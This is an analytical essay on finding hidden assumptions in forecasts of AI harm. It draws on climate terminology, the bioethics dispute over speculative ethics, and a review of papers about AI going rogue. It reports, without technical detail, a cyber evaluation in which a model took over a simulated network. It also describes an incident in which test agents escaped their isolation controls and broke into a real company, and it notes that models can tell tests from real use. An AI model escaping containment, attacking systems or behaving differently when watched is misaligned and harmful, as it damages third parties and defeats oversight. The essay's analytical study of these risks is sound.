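# How to expose hidden assumptions in forecasts of AI harms before they shape policy

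## What a forecast of AI harm takes for granted

A forecast of AI harm is a claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will or may cause a specific kind of damage, such as mass unemployment, a failed power grid or an engineered epidemic. Some give a date and a probability, but many give neither. Company executives, academics, officials and journalists make them. Governments back a recurring scientific review, the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used specially prepared scenarios and forecasts to show policymakers how widely the possible outcomes vary.

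Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI agents will cause a 10-billion-dollar outage by 2029. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for instance by writing and running code. The forecast rests on many hidden assumptions, though it looks precise because it gives a cause, a cost and a date. Hidden assumptions are things that must be true for the forecast to follow but that the forecaster has not stated. Some of them hardly matter, but others are load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion, or the policy somebody draws from it, would change if they were false.

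### Six kinds of claim

The outage sentence is a prediction, an attempt to say what will actually happen. Climate scientists have published definitions of such terms, and most of them also apply to AI. The *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* from California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, reproduces the wording of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A prediction estimates the actual course of the climate, while a projection gives the climate's simulated response to one assumed path of emissions.

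A conditional projection about AI might read: "If agents' skill at breaking into networks keeps growing at today's rate, they will be able to shut down a large bank by 2029." The speaker has not said that the rate will hold. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that if exponential progress continues, AI will surpass humans at essentially everything within a few years, and he added that the condition "is not certain" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). According to the glossary entry *prediction* by IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel, a projection becomes a prediction when somebody calls it the most likely. The speaker then has to defend the condition, even though the underlying model has not changed.

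A scenario describes a course of events, such as "In March 2028 an agent that maintains a payment network deletes the wrong files, and shops in eleven countries stop taking cards." The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* says that a scenario must be plausible and internally consistent, and that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts", so showing that one is improbable does not refute it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei presents his own warnings this way, saying that he does not mean to convey certainty "or even likelihood".

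A probability estimate, such as "There is a 15 percent chance of such an outage by 2029," sounds more modest than the bare prediction. But it needs all the same definitions, because nobody can give odds on an event without knowing what would count as one.

The last two kinds are the easiest to confuse. A capability claim is about what a system can do under stated conditions, for example "Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts." A risk claim is about how likely and how large a harm is in the world, for example "Agents could close hospitals with old networks for a week, and one hospital in fifty will probably suffer this by 2029." The IPCC treats climate risk as arising from the interaction of a hazard, the exposure of people or systems to it, and their vulnerability, and a capability claim covers at most the hazard.

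### The chain from a test to a loss

Most forecasts of AI harm depend on the same sequence of steps between the capability and the damage. In the outage forecast, the steps are as follows.

1. In a test, an AI agent can disable the kind of system whose failure would cost billions.
2. Agents with that ability are at work where such systems run, or attackers have got hold of them.
3. Outside the test the agents do what they did inside it, whether by mistake, on somebody's orders or against everybody's.
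4. The defences fail. These include monitoring software, backups, human operators and the developer's power to cut off access.
5. The damage reaches 10 billion dollars.

All of this has to happen by the stated date, and while companies and governments carry on much as they do now.

The evidence for the first step is good. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of Anthropic's model on a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average; no earlier model had finished it. But the staff had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The simulation also had no active defenders and no penalty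 for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but cannot say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones, which leaves step 4 open.

An incident in July 2026 went further along the chain. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that agents in an internal security evaluation at OpenAI got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full control of one. So the third step has happened, and some real defences failed. The fifth step did not follow. OpenAI said that the availability of services was unaffected, and Amodei, in the essay quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, calls the economic damage minimal.

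He was worried about the next incident. In September 2026 he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents "could be capable" of taking over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller), at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collects reactions from security specialists, which are easier to assess when sorted by the step they bear on. Numa Dhamani of iVerify asked what "take over" means in practice, given that the internet runs on many unlike networks. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, whereas a swarm needs models and computing power. If the models are commercial, the vendor can monitor them and cut them off, and if they are open, the attacker still has to pay for the computing.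 This bears on steps 2 and 4. Sabin also notes that the agents in the July incident had their safety filters switched off for the test, which bears on step 3. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, however, argued that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. If he is right, the large loss at step 5 does not depend on taking over the internet, so most of the danger remains even though Dhamani's objection is sound.

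If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, which is much lower than most people would guess. Each estimate has to take the earlier steps into account. An agent that passes the hardest tests is also more likely to beat the defences, so a forecaster who estimates each step in isolation and multiplies will get a figure that is too low. A criminal's agent could cause an outage, but so could a maintenance agent that makes a mistake. If these two routes are independent and each has a 33 percent chance, the chance that at least one leads to an outage is 55 percent. A critic who shows that one step of one route would fail has therefore not ruled out the other route.

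### Where the hidden assumptions sit

The assumptions behind a forecast of harm fall into six kinds, and each kind tends to turn up at particular places on the chain.

| Kind of assumption | Unstated in the outage forecast | Place on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | "Agent" covers a program that a criminal directs; "by 2029" means before 1 January of that year; losses from several linked failures count as one outage | Steps 1 and 5, and the date |
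| Causes | The outage would not have happened without the agent | The links from step 3 to step 5 |
| Continued trends | Agents go on improving at the recent rate, and money and chips do not run short | Step 1 and the date |
| Human and institutional response | Operators do not stop the failure early, developers do not withdraw the agent, and no new law gets in the way | Step 4 and unchanged policy |
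| Timing | Agents spread to important systems faster than defenders repair those systems | The gaps between steps, and the date |
| Values | Money is the right measure of the harm, and 10 billion dollars is enough of it to justify action | Step 5, and the move from forecast to policy |

Definitions can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even the invented forecast is ambiguous by up to a year, since "by 2029" could mean the start of that year or the end.

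A run of failures in the United States in November 2026 shows how much a forecast of harm caused by AI depends on what counts as a cause. On 12 November Microsoft's office services went down around the world. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, halted departures nationwide, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Transportation Secretary put the cost of the flight shutdown in the billions, which is close to the size of the outage in the forecast. Microsoft blamed a software defect, and the head of the FAA said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Yet Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that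 the Homeland Security Secretary went on national television and repeated an unnamed technology contact's belief that AI was behind the failures. Senator Mark Warner said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that AI now finds flaws in so many systems so quickly that companies and agencies must patch them all at once, and that this strain contributes to the outages.

The unnamed contact's opinion is weak evidence, and the technical findings, though preliminary, are much better. Warner's point is harder to dismiss because it is compatible with all of those findings. If the same two weeks of events happened in 2028, a forecaster who accepted indirect causes could say the forecast had come true, while a critic who wanted to see an agent's commands in the logs would say it had failed, even though they agreed on all the facts.

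The dollar value of a harm is just as uncertain. News Ghana's *Cloudflare Software Bug Disrupts Major Websites Across Globe* reports that when the internet company Cloudflare suffered a software fault of about four hours in November 2025, a website maintenance firm put the losses at 5 to 15 billion dollars an hour. This is a vendor's estimate and deserves little trust, but a forecaster who adopted it would have to conclude that a bug not involving AI reached the 10-billion-dollar threshold within two hours, and that the threshold is therefore rather low.

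Sarma and colleagues say more openly than most that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement. They list what could end these trends: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. Progress can also outpace current trends. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

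Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. The precedents for timing vary widely. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A forecaster who expects the outage by 2029 assumes that agents in banks and control rooms will spread more like ChatGPT than like electric motors. That assumption needs an argument, because a bank cannot rewire its payment system as quickly as a person can sign up for a chatbot.

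Assumptions about values affect what people think should follow from the outage, not whether it happens. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently. The effect is strongest where the harm has no upper limit. As Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues, almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against human extinction, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability, which for extinction is in dispute.

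### Reassurance needs a chain too

"No serious harm is coming" is also a forecast, and it requires more assumptions than it seems to. A forecast that AI will cause an outage comes true if every step in just one route to that outage happens. The forecast of no serious harm comes true only if every route is blocked at some step and stays blocked indefinitely, because it gives no end date. Anyone making this forecast also needs a definition of "serious", a view of which outages count as caused by AI, and some confidence that defenders will keep up.

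People usually justify such confidence by pointing to tests that a model failed. In its evaluation, Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. The AI Security Institute warned at the time against concluding that industrial plant was safe for the time being, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office-computer part of the exercise. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos then solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. More generally, Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

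None of this shows that the alarming forecast is true. The institute's simulations had no active defenders, so anyone who cites the result as grounds for alarm or for calm has to assume how such defenders would change it.

### Before a law or a budget rests on it

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Finding a forecast's hidden assumptions leaves the dilemma in place but breaks the question of whether the forecast is true into several smaller ones, some of which a ministry could answer within months. For example, testers can check whether agents can get past an active security team.

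The assumptions also determine which policy makes sense. If the outage forecast depends mainly on attackers getting hold of capable agents, it supports controlling access to the models. If it depends on weak defences, the money should go to the people who run the networks. And if Warner is right about patching, a law that licenses agents would miss the problem, because the outages would come from engineers installing repairs in a hurry. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans across most work) and with how much warning they believed they had. A definition is harder to revise once it is in a statute, because the legislature has to pass another statute to remove it.

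Some measures hardly depend on the forecast. Backup systems for air traffic control and bank payments would limit the loss from a contractor's faulty router as well as from an agent's attack, so they would be worth funding even if most of the assumptions in the table were wrong. A licensing law for agents depends on several of those assumptions at once, so it is worth grading them by how much the case for the law depends on each and how likely each is to be wrong.

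## The bioethics dispute over speculation about future technology

In the 2000s, philosophers and bioethicists argued about whether anyone should spend time on forecasts about technology that nobody has built yet. They argued mostly about nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms) and about implants, drugs and gene editing that might one day extend human abilities. Critics used the name "speculative ethics" for moral argument about technologies that do not exist or may never work.

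In 2003 three researchers in Toronto warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Rip counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports on the subject. They thought ethics had now moved ahead of the science, with ethicists writing about devices that read people's thoughts while more ordinary developments went unexamined. The best-known scenario came from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, in which self-replicating machines turn the world into "grey goo". King, Whitaker and Jones report in *Speculative Ethics* that Drexler later accepted that nanoscale manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, and that informed debate moved on to more ordinary questions, such as whether nanoparticles are toxic.

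### How the condition goes missing

The most influential attack on speculation about future technology came from Alfred Nordmann, in *If and Then* (2007). He criticizes a type of sentence he calls the "if and then". The first half supposes a technology, and the second half gives a consequence that seems to demand action now. By the time readers reach the second half, they have stopped treating the technology as a supposition. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional.

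Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. He grants that if we could stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version of the argument, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder, however remote the prospect. Nordmann does not name anyone who made exactly this claim. The closest he cites is a remark by Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for life extension, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

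The statement "if the treatment arrives, then we must decide who gets it" can be true even if the treatment never arrives, and in that case nothing follows about whether we must decide. To conclude that we have a duty today, a speaker has to add that the treatment is likely enough to matter, that it will come soon enough for waiting to do harm, and that acting now would help. These are the hidden assumptions of the "if and then", and each can be false even if the others are true.

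Nordmann collects ways in which even careful people drop the "if" from claims about future technology. A 2006 *Guardian* article predicted that within 30 years people would routinely use brain implants and live to 110. The writer called this anything but far-fetched, basing her judgement on the fierce debate about it rather than on consultations with brain scientists. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan grouped enhancement with farming, plumbing and clothes as attempts to transcend our nature, which makes a sceptic about implants seem to be objecting to plumbing as well. Nordmann answers that plumbing makes the world easier for people with ordinary bodies but doesn't change those bodies. Comparisons like Caplan's can also be used to reassure people. Someone who says that AI is only another tool, like the calculator, has assumed that it can do only the kinds of damage that tools do.

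Extrapolation is harder to resist because it comes with numbers. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. These devices carried 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 four years later. Assuming "a similar rate of progress", the draft projected that patients would communicate at about the speed of speech by 2020. If people speak 150 five-letter words per minute, matching them would take about 6,000 bits per minute, at Nordmann's eight bits per letter. Growth by a factor of 20 every four years would reach that rate around 2013, while growth by a constant amount each year would reach only about 22 letters per minute in 2020. The 2020 date therefore depends on a further assumption that the minutes, as quoted, do not state. Nordmann's deeper objection is that spelling by concentration is not an early stage of transmitting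 thoughts, so there was no trend towards thought-reading to extend.

Nordmann also criticised an argument about AI that Nick Bostrom made in 2006. Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well turn out to be false, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann reads this as a step from "we cannot be sure that it is impossible" to "we must take it seriously", and compares it with creationists' demand for absolute proof of evolution. The comparison is unfair, because Bostrom was asking readers to consider a possibility, and he was right that "no human-level AI by 2050" is a forecast with its own assumptions. The survey that Sarma and colleagues cite gives a median date of 2047 for human-level AI. That date may be wrong, but Nordmann called the prospect "incredible", a judgement that did not hold up for 20 years. He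 still has a point about the burden of proof. We cannot derive a probability from not knowing whether something is possible, and a writer who wants a government to spend money on it has to offer some evidence.

### Credulity, waste and unintelligible questions

Nordmann's first objection is that foresight which depends on credulity deserves no serious attention. He bases this on a distinction between what is physically possible, meaning that it doesn't contradict the laws of nature, and what is technically possible, meaning that humans can build it. A swarm of tiny robots that repairs every cell in a body may break no law of physics, but building one would take materials, a method, and some way for the robots to find the damaged cells. Nordmann thinks many promises about nanotechnology rest on the unexamined assumption that whatever is physically possible is also technically possible.

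The distinction is sound, but people can put a technology on the wrong side of it. Nordmann cites Alasdair Urquhart, who contrasted devices that could be physically built with objects that exist only in the mathematical sense. Urquhart's example of the second sort was a machine that wins Turing's imitation game by passing for a human in conversation. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, note that by some standards a program first did this in 2014. King and colleagues cite biologists who published the claim in 1984 that mammals could not be cloned. Dolly the sheep was born in 1996. A judgement that something is technically impossible is therefore also a forecast, and it needs a date and reasons like any other.

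The second objection is that speculation wastes ethical concern. Nordmann argues that this concern is scarce, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less left for what is already happening. He and Rip give the example of deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease. The electrodes can also change a patient's mood and even personality. Nordmann and Rip say ethicists mostly ignored this while worrying about the privacy of thoughts that no machine could read. King and colleagues make the objection a matter of justice. They argue that famine and unequal health care are causing suffering now, so a philosopher who works on frozen bodies should justify that choice.

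This objection rests on the empirical premise that attention to distant dangers reduces the attention available for present ones. Survey experiments can test that premise, but Nordmann and Rip offer only examples. The stem-cell research case, in which King and colleagues complain that debate over the moral status of embryos led to neglect of informed consent and the exploitation of women, fits the premise poorly. Researchers were destroying real embryos at the time, so the topic that dominated the debate was not speculative. The case shows that attention is limited, but not that speculation uses it up.

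Nordmann's third objection is that some of the questions make no sense. To say that technology would improve humanity, one needs a standpoint from which to compare humanity with something else, and he thinks nobody has one. One such question is whether the world would be better if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, or whether a crowd of them would start fighting each other. He concludes that enthusiasts avoid the question of improvement by treating a person as a bundle of functions and asking whether each could be faster or stronger.

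This objection has little force against most forecasts of AI harm. Everyone understands, for example, what it means for a hospital to lose its network for a week. The objection matters more for existential risk, which covers human extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction is clear enough. But a forecast that people will survive but lose their prospects needs a standard for what those prospects were, and forecasters seldom state one.

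### Back to the evidence of the present

Nordmann accepts some "if" statements about the future. He contrasts the ones he rejects with the claim that if current warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. He says people responded by asking whether they had reason to believe that the trends would continue and whether anything could stop them, and nobody worked out an ethics for life under water. Researchers can investigate both questions, which are about the present and the past. The flooding would also require no breakthrough in basic science and no new human ability.

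A reader can examine Amodei's conditional about exponential progress in the same way, by asking what has been growing, what has driven the growth, and whether the drivers will last. But the parallel with climate is imperfect. Nordmann observes that the climate extrapolation comes from a physical model, as the natural consequence of conditions that humans created. Nobody has a comparable model of AI progress. Nordmann also notes that even Moore's Law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips, held partly because the industry used it as a plan.

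Nordmann's contrast also doesn't imply that people should ignore the "then" until the "if" is certain. Once the evidence for warming was strong, it became reasonable to plan for its consequences even though much remained uncertain, which is why a utilities regulator in California needs a glossary of climate adaptation. The contrast shows what to examine first, but it doesn't provide a threshold for when to start preparing.

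Nordmann and Rip wanted somebody to do this checking routinely. They saw little incentive, and hardly any institutional structure, for holding people to their claims about nanotechnology, and they called for public discussion of the "quality of promises". Their examples show how to check a forecast by finding the slowest thing it needs. Visions of brain implants drew on rapid progress in sensors and imaging, but the implants would also need advances in linguistics, cognitive psychology and neurophysiology, where progress is usually much slower. Promises of better diagnosis assumed that more data would help, but data are of little use to a doctor until somebody has established what causes the disease. A forecast of an AI-designed epidemic has the same weakness if it extrapolates from the speed of software and takes the laboratory work for granted.

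They also suspected a conflict of interest. The most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate, because philosophers who discuss a technology's dangers make its powers more credible. Nordmann cites Petra Gehring's argument that people help to produce a future when they let it shape their present conduct. Schick, whom Johnson and Romanis quote, similarly worries about visions that take over the present, and asks bioethicists to assess them critically so that their ethics remains "of and for the present". An AI company that warns of its own product's power may be sincere and may also be advertising. Its motive does not settle whether the warning is true, so the claim itself has to be checked.

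Reassurance raises a similar problem. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, describe what Steve Rayner called the "novelty trap". Advocates announce a revolution, but when sceptics ask about unintended consequences, they answer that the technology is continuous with what everyone already knows. If the advocates mean both, they should explain what is new and what is not. Shelley-Egan and De Jong add that critics can fall into the opposite trap and dismiss a real change because they have heard similar worries before.

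### The case for speculating anyway

Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that if ethicists may discuss only what exists or is about to exist, scientists will get no ethical guidance when choosing what to work on next, and some of the most important projects in ethics will become impossible. She regarded the amount of speculation as a distraction. She thought people should ask where their effort would do most to bring about what is valuable, and that the answer will sometimes be a remote possibility. King and colleagues, who side with Nordmann, acknowledge that their case would be incomplete without an answer to her.

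Roache is right that improbability alone is no reason to ignore a harm. Suppose one harm would cost 50 million dollars and has a 90 percent chance of happening, while another would cost 10 billion and has a 1 percent chance. The expected losses are 45 million and 100 million dollars, so a policymaker who considered only likely harms would address the smaller expected loss. But in speculative cases, nobody knows the probabilities that Roache's standard requires. If the second harm's chance is really 1 in 100,000, its expected loss falls to 100,000 dollars and the order reverses.

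Her side has a second argument, which is about timing and does not depend on such numbers. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) centres the dispute on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and users have built so much around it that changing it is hard. Ethicists who refuse to speculate are in effect choosing to wait until then.

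The critics' own chapter contains the best evidence for early ethical work. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led the American genome institute, imagined a 23-year-old in 2010 whose doctor runs a battery of genetic tests and prescribes drugs to match. King and colleagues count this as a failed forecast, since medicine had not reached that level by 2010. But they also report that the Human Genome Project spent 5 percent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, and that this work helped people draw up guidelines and legislation on genetic information. The preparation was useful even though the dates were wrong, presumably because questions about genetic tests and health insurance arise even when the tests predict badly.

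Johnson and Romanis add that speculation has uses besides immediate policy, such as isolating a principle. The philosopher James Rachels imagined two men who each stand to gain from the death of a six-year-old cousin. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. If killing were in itself worse than letting die, Jones should seem less bad than Smith, but Rachels thought he did not. The example is useful even if it never happened. Nordmann allows improbable scenarios like this one when people use them to understand themselves and do not present them as foresight.

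Speculation can also make a present problem more visible. Claire Horn imagined artificial wombs arriving in today's health systems, with white women choosing how much risk to take in becoming parents and Black women coerced into using the machines. Her subject is existing inequality, so her argument holds even if nobody ever builds the device. Michelfelder's *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011) makes a similar case for computing, where speculation can bring out values and questions that would otherwise be overlooked.

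The main disagreement is over whether speculation helps people prepare for a technology. Johnson and Romanis cite the Moral Machine, a website that asked the public whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, such as a toddler or an old woman. They praise it for starting before such cars were common. But they also report that legal cases about these cars had mostly concerned the human driver's responsibility, including whether the driver had been paying attention, because most of the systems still needed a human driver. The public had therefore considered a different question from the one the courts faced. The website's dilemmas may become relevant once cars no longer need drivers, but until then the example supports Nordmann at least as well as it supports his opponents.

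### Limits on plausibility, time and use

Hardly anyone in the debate now defends either banning speculation or leaving it unrestricted, and several writers have proposed limits. Johnson and Romanis speak of "grounded" speculation, and de Jong says that even the critics accept speculation that is controlled or responsible. "Constrained speculation" is a convenient label for speculation that stays within stated limits on plausibility, time and use, though none of these writers uses the term.

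*The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics* (Racine, Rubio and colleagues, 2014) defines speculation as an effort to foresee scenarios and their outcomes from assumptions that nobody can currently verify. Because this definition depends on assumptions rather than dates, a claim about next year can qualify as easily as one about 2100. The paper's test case was "cognitive enhancement", meaning healthy people taking prescription drugs to work or study better. Johnson and Romanis draw on the paper to distinguish thinking that starts from complete unknowns from thinking that starts from incomplete scientific evidence. Grounded speculation needs solid scientific knowledge and an author who marks where that knowledge ends.

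Racine and colleagues also warn against treating a technology's spread as inevitable. When bioethicists discussed study drugs this way, they may have lent support to the argument that society should accept their use because it was coming anyway. Their assumption went well beyond what anyone knew about how people used the drugs. Officials make the same assumption when they debate how AI agents should run hospital networks without asking whether they should run them at all.

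Alarming arguments can contain this mistake too. Maxwell Mehlman warned that genetic enhancement would produce an underclass of people who could not afford it. According to Johnson and Romanis, his warning assumes that scientists will be able to edit the many genes behind a trait such as intelligence, and that a private market will sell the result. They say that the tools available when they wrote could not successfully edit more than one gene at a time. The underclass might therefore not appear, even if Mehlman's moral concern is justified.

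Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, generalises from such cases that ethical arguments about new technology depend on assumptions about the future, so somebody has to examine what kind of knowledge supports those assumptions before judging the ethics. In practice, this means taking a moral conclusion, such as "governments must license AI agents", and working back to the factual claims it depends on. Some of these claims will rest on tests, some on a trend, and some only on repetition. De Jong reports that Grunwald also asks what a vision of the future means to the people who promote it, since their description of a technology sets the terms of later debate.

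Johnson and Romanis want authors to state their values too. Several philosophers had presented artificial wombs as a compromise on abortion, because a woman could end her pregnancy and the foetus would survive. This assumes that abortion is a problem to be solved, and most of them never mentioned the assumption. Somebody who regards abortion as ordinary health care has no reason to look for a compromise. Such disclosures are rare, partly because researchers under pressure to publish have to make their topic sound urgent.

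Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, shows why a forecast needs a time limit. King and colleagues list the obstacles to revival, which include ice damage, cracks in the frozen tissue, toxic chemicals and whatever killed the patient. A believer can reply to each that science will solve it eventually and that a frozen patient can wait. No observation could count against that reply. The same is true of a forecast that AI will "one day" cause a disaster, and of an assurance that engineers will "eventually" make it safe.

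A different approach adjusts the questions to the state of the technology. Brey (2012) had already observed that during basic research there may be no knowledge at all of future devices, so reflection on their consequences "may be wholly speculative". De Jong turns this into a scale based on NASA's Technology Readiness Levels, which run from basic research at level 1 to a product on the market at level 9. The scale matches these levels with what de Jong calls ethics readiness, the degree to which a technology can support detailed ethical scrutiny.

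At levels 1 to 3, de Jong would have ethicists study who is making promises about the technology, whom those promises would benefit, and what words like "autonomy" mean in them. At levels 4 to 6, prototypes exist and ethicists can start to answer questions about consequences. From level 7 onwards, they should focus mainly on consequences, because people are about to live with them or already do. De Jong calls this a rule of thumb and allows exceptions when a writer argues for them. The main exception is for catastrophic harm. Large quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption, are still at the lowest levels, yet governments are already preparing to replace that encryption. De Jong thinks the severity of the harm may justify this, provided the expectations about the technology are realistic and well supported.

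The exception is necessary, but it lets back in many of the scenarios the rule was meant to exclude, because the most speculative scenarios tend to be the most catastrophic. The rule's effect then depends on what counts as well supported, which de Jong leaves to further research. AI is also hard to place at a single level. A chatbot with 100 million users is at level 9, but even its developer may not know whether it can attack a power station. The level therefore has to apply to the particular ability in the forecast rather than to "AI", just as de Jong separates quantum sensors, which are nearly ready, from quantum computers.

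Maslen (2015) argues in *Speculating about technology in ethics* that the more a writer has to guess about a technology, the more the conclusions should stay theoretical. For example, asking whether surgeons would have a duty to take a perfectly safe pill that cures tiredness may teach us something about professional duties. But a college of surgeons could not use the answer to decide what to say about modafinil, a real wakefulness drug that has side effects, works differently in different people and changes how much they need to sleep afterwards.

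Maslen's rule is the least restrictive of these limits because it forbids no topic. It also guards against a common fault in policy writing, where an author assumes a future technology in the introduction and recommends a law in the last paragraph. But the rule needs exceptions, because otherwise no government could replace its encryption until somebody had built a machine that could break it.

### A sentence about machines and the criminal law

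One of the claims Nordmann collected in 2007, which he attributes to the futurologist Ian Pearson and many others, is that if machines come to act more and more on their own, we need to change criminal law so that it can hold them responsible. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harm of roughly the kind this claim presupposes. The following comparison applies the limits to the claim as of 2007 and as of July 2026.

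| Question | Asked in 2007 | Asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build it? | Nobody had demonstrated a program that could plan a break-in for itself | Yes; OpenAI's agents broke into a real company |
| What supports it at present? | A general expectation that machines would get cleverer | Test results and reports of incidents |
| By when? | No date | No date, but the condition is at least partly met |
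| Which values does it assume? | That a machine can deserve blame, or that blaming one would do some good | The same |
| How mature is the ability? | Basic research, so ask what "act on their own" means | Agents are in use, so ask who suffers and who pays |
| What can the answer support? | A theory of responsibility | Rules for the agents that exist |

It was right to reject the if-then claim as a guide to legislation in 2007. A parliament that followed it would have written offences for machines nobody could describe, and would probably have chosen the wrong remedy. The "if" has since largely come true, but the "then" still does not follow. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the useful questions were about the company that ran the agents, which has money, staff and a duty to take care. An agent has none of these, and prison would not deter it.

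Whether the limits would have wrongly excluded the harm depends on how people applied them. Maslen's would have let philosophers work on machine agency but kept the results out of legislation. De Jong's would have had them study the concept first and the consequences later, as the technology matured. Nordmann's would have been the damaging one, because he put machine agency on a list of futures that distract from real concerns, and a funder who took the list as final would have supported no work on the subject for 19 years. That funder would have made the same mistake as the biologists who declared cloning impossible, treating a fair reading of one year's evidence as a permanent verdict.

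The remedy is to decide in advance what would reopen the question. An obvious signpost for this sentence is the first test in which a program takes over a network without human help. Claude Mythos Preview passed such a test on the AI Security Institute's simulated company network only a few months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and few legislatures can amend a criminal code that quickly. An earlier signpost, such as the first program to complete half the steps of an attack, would have given legislatures more time. It would also have raised more false alarms, and somebody would have had to pay for the work that followed each one.

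## Reviews that search published arguments for unstated premises

Nordmann chose his examples of the "if and then" by hand, so they cannot show how common the fault is. To find out, someone has to read a whole body of texts and ask the same questions about each, which social scientists call coding. A reader attaches labels from a fixed list to passages or whole texts, and a second reader repeats the work so the two can compare results.

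Coding a text for its assumptions is difficult because the coder is looking for something the author did not write. Logicians call an argument with a missing premise an enthymeme. An example is "Programs now beat every human at chess, so they will soon manage companies better than executives do." The coder writes down the conclusion and the stated premise, then looks for the weakest claim that would connect them. Here that claim is roughly that skill at a game with fixed rules carries over to work without fixed rules. A hostile coder could supply a stronger claim, such as "managing a company is just a game", but this would be unfair because it is easy to mock and the author's argument doesn't need it.

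### Eighty-one papers about AI out of control

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, coded academic papers about AI escaping human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for AI in combination with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 records, of which 188 remained after they removed duplicates. Reading the abstracts reduced these to 110, and 81 of those met their criteria on a full reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and filled in a coding sheet on how its authors defined AI and linked it to existential risk, how they treated time and probability, and which social and material conditions they mentioned.

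Many of the authors define AI by comparing it with people, through the Turing test, games such as chess, or a list of abilities at which a machine would have to beat humans. A "considerable proportion" bring in consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Saavedra-Rivano, for example, divides the short term from the long term at the point when AI becomes self-conscious. Bareis and colleagues object that such authors tend to assert that machines will reach these states without showing how, and that they shift from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The unstated premise, which many philosophers and neuroscientists dispute, is that consciousness will emerge once algorithms perform well enough.

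However, the argument often does not depend on that premise. An agent that shuts down a hospital network does the same damage whether or not it is conscious. A few authors in the corpus avoid the problem altogether. Bajgar and Horenovsky start from the rights to life, security and property and ask whether a system threatens them, so they can apply the same test to a robotic cleaner and to a superintelligence.

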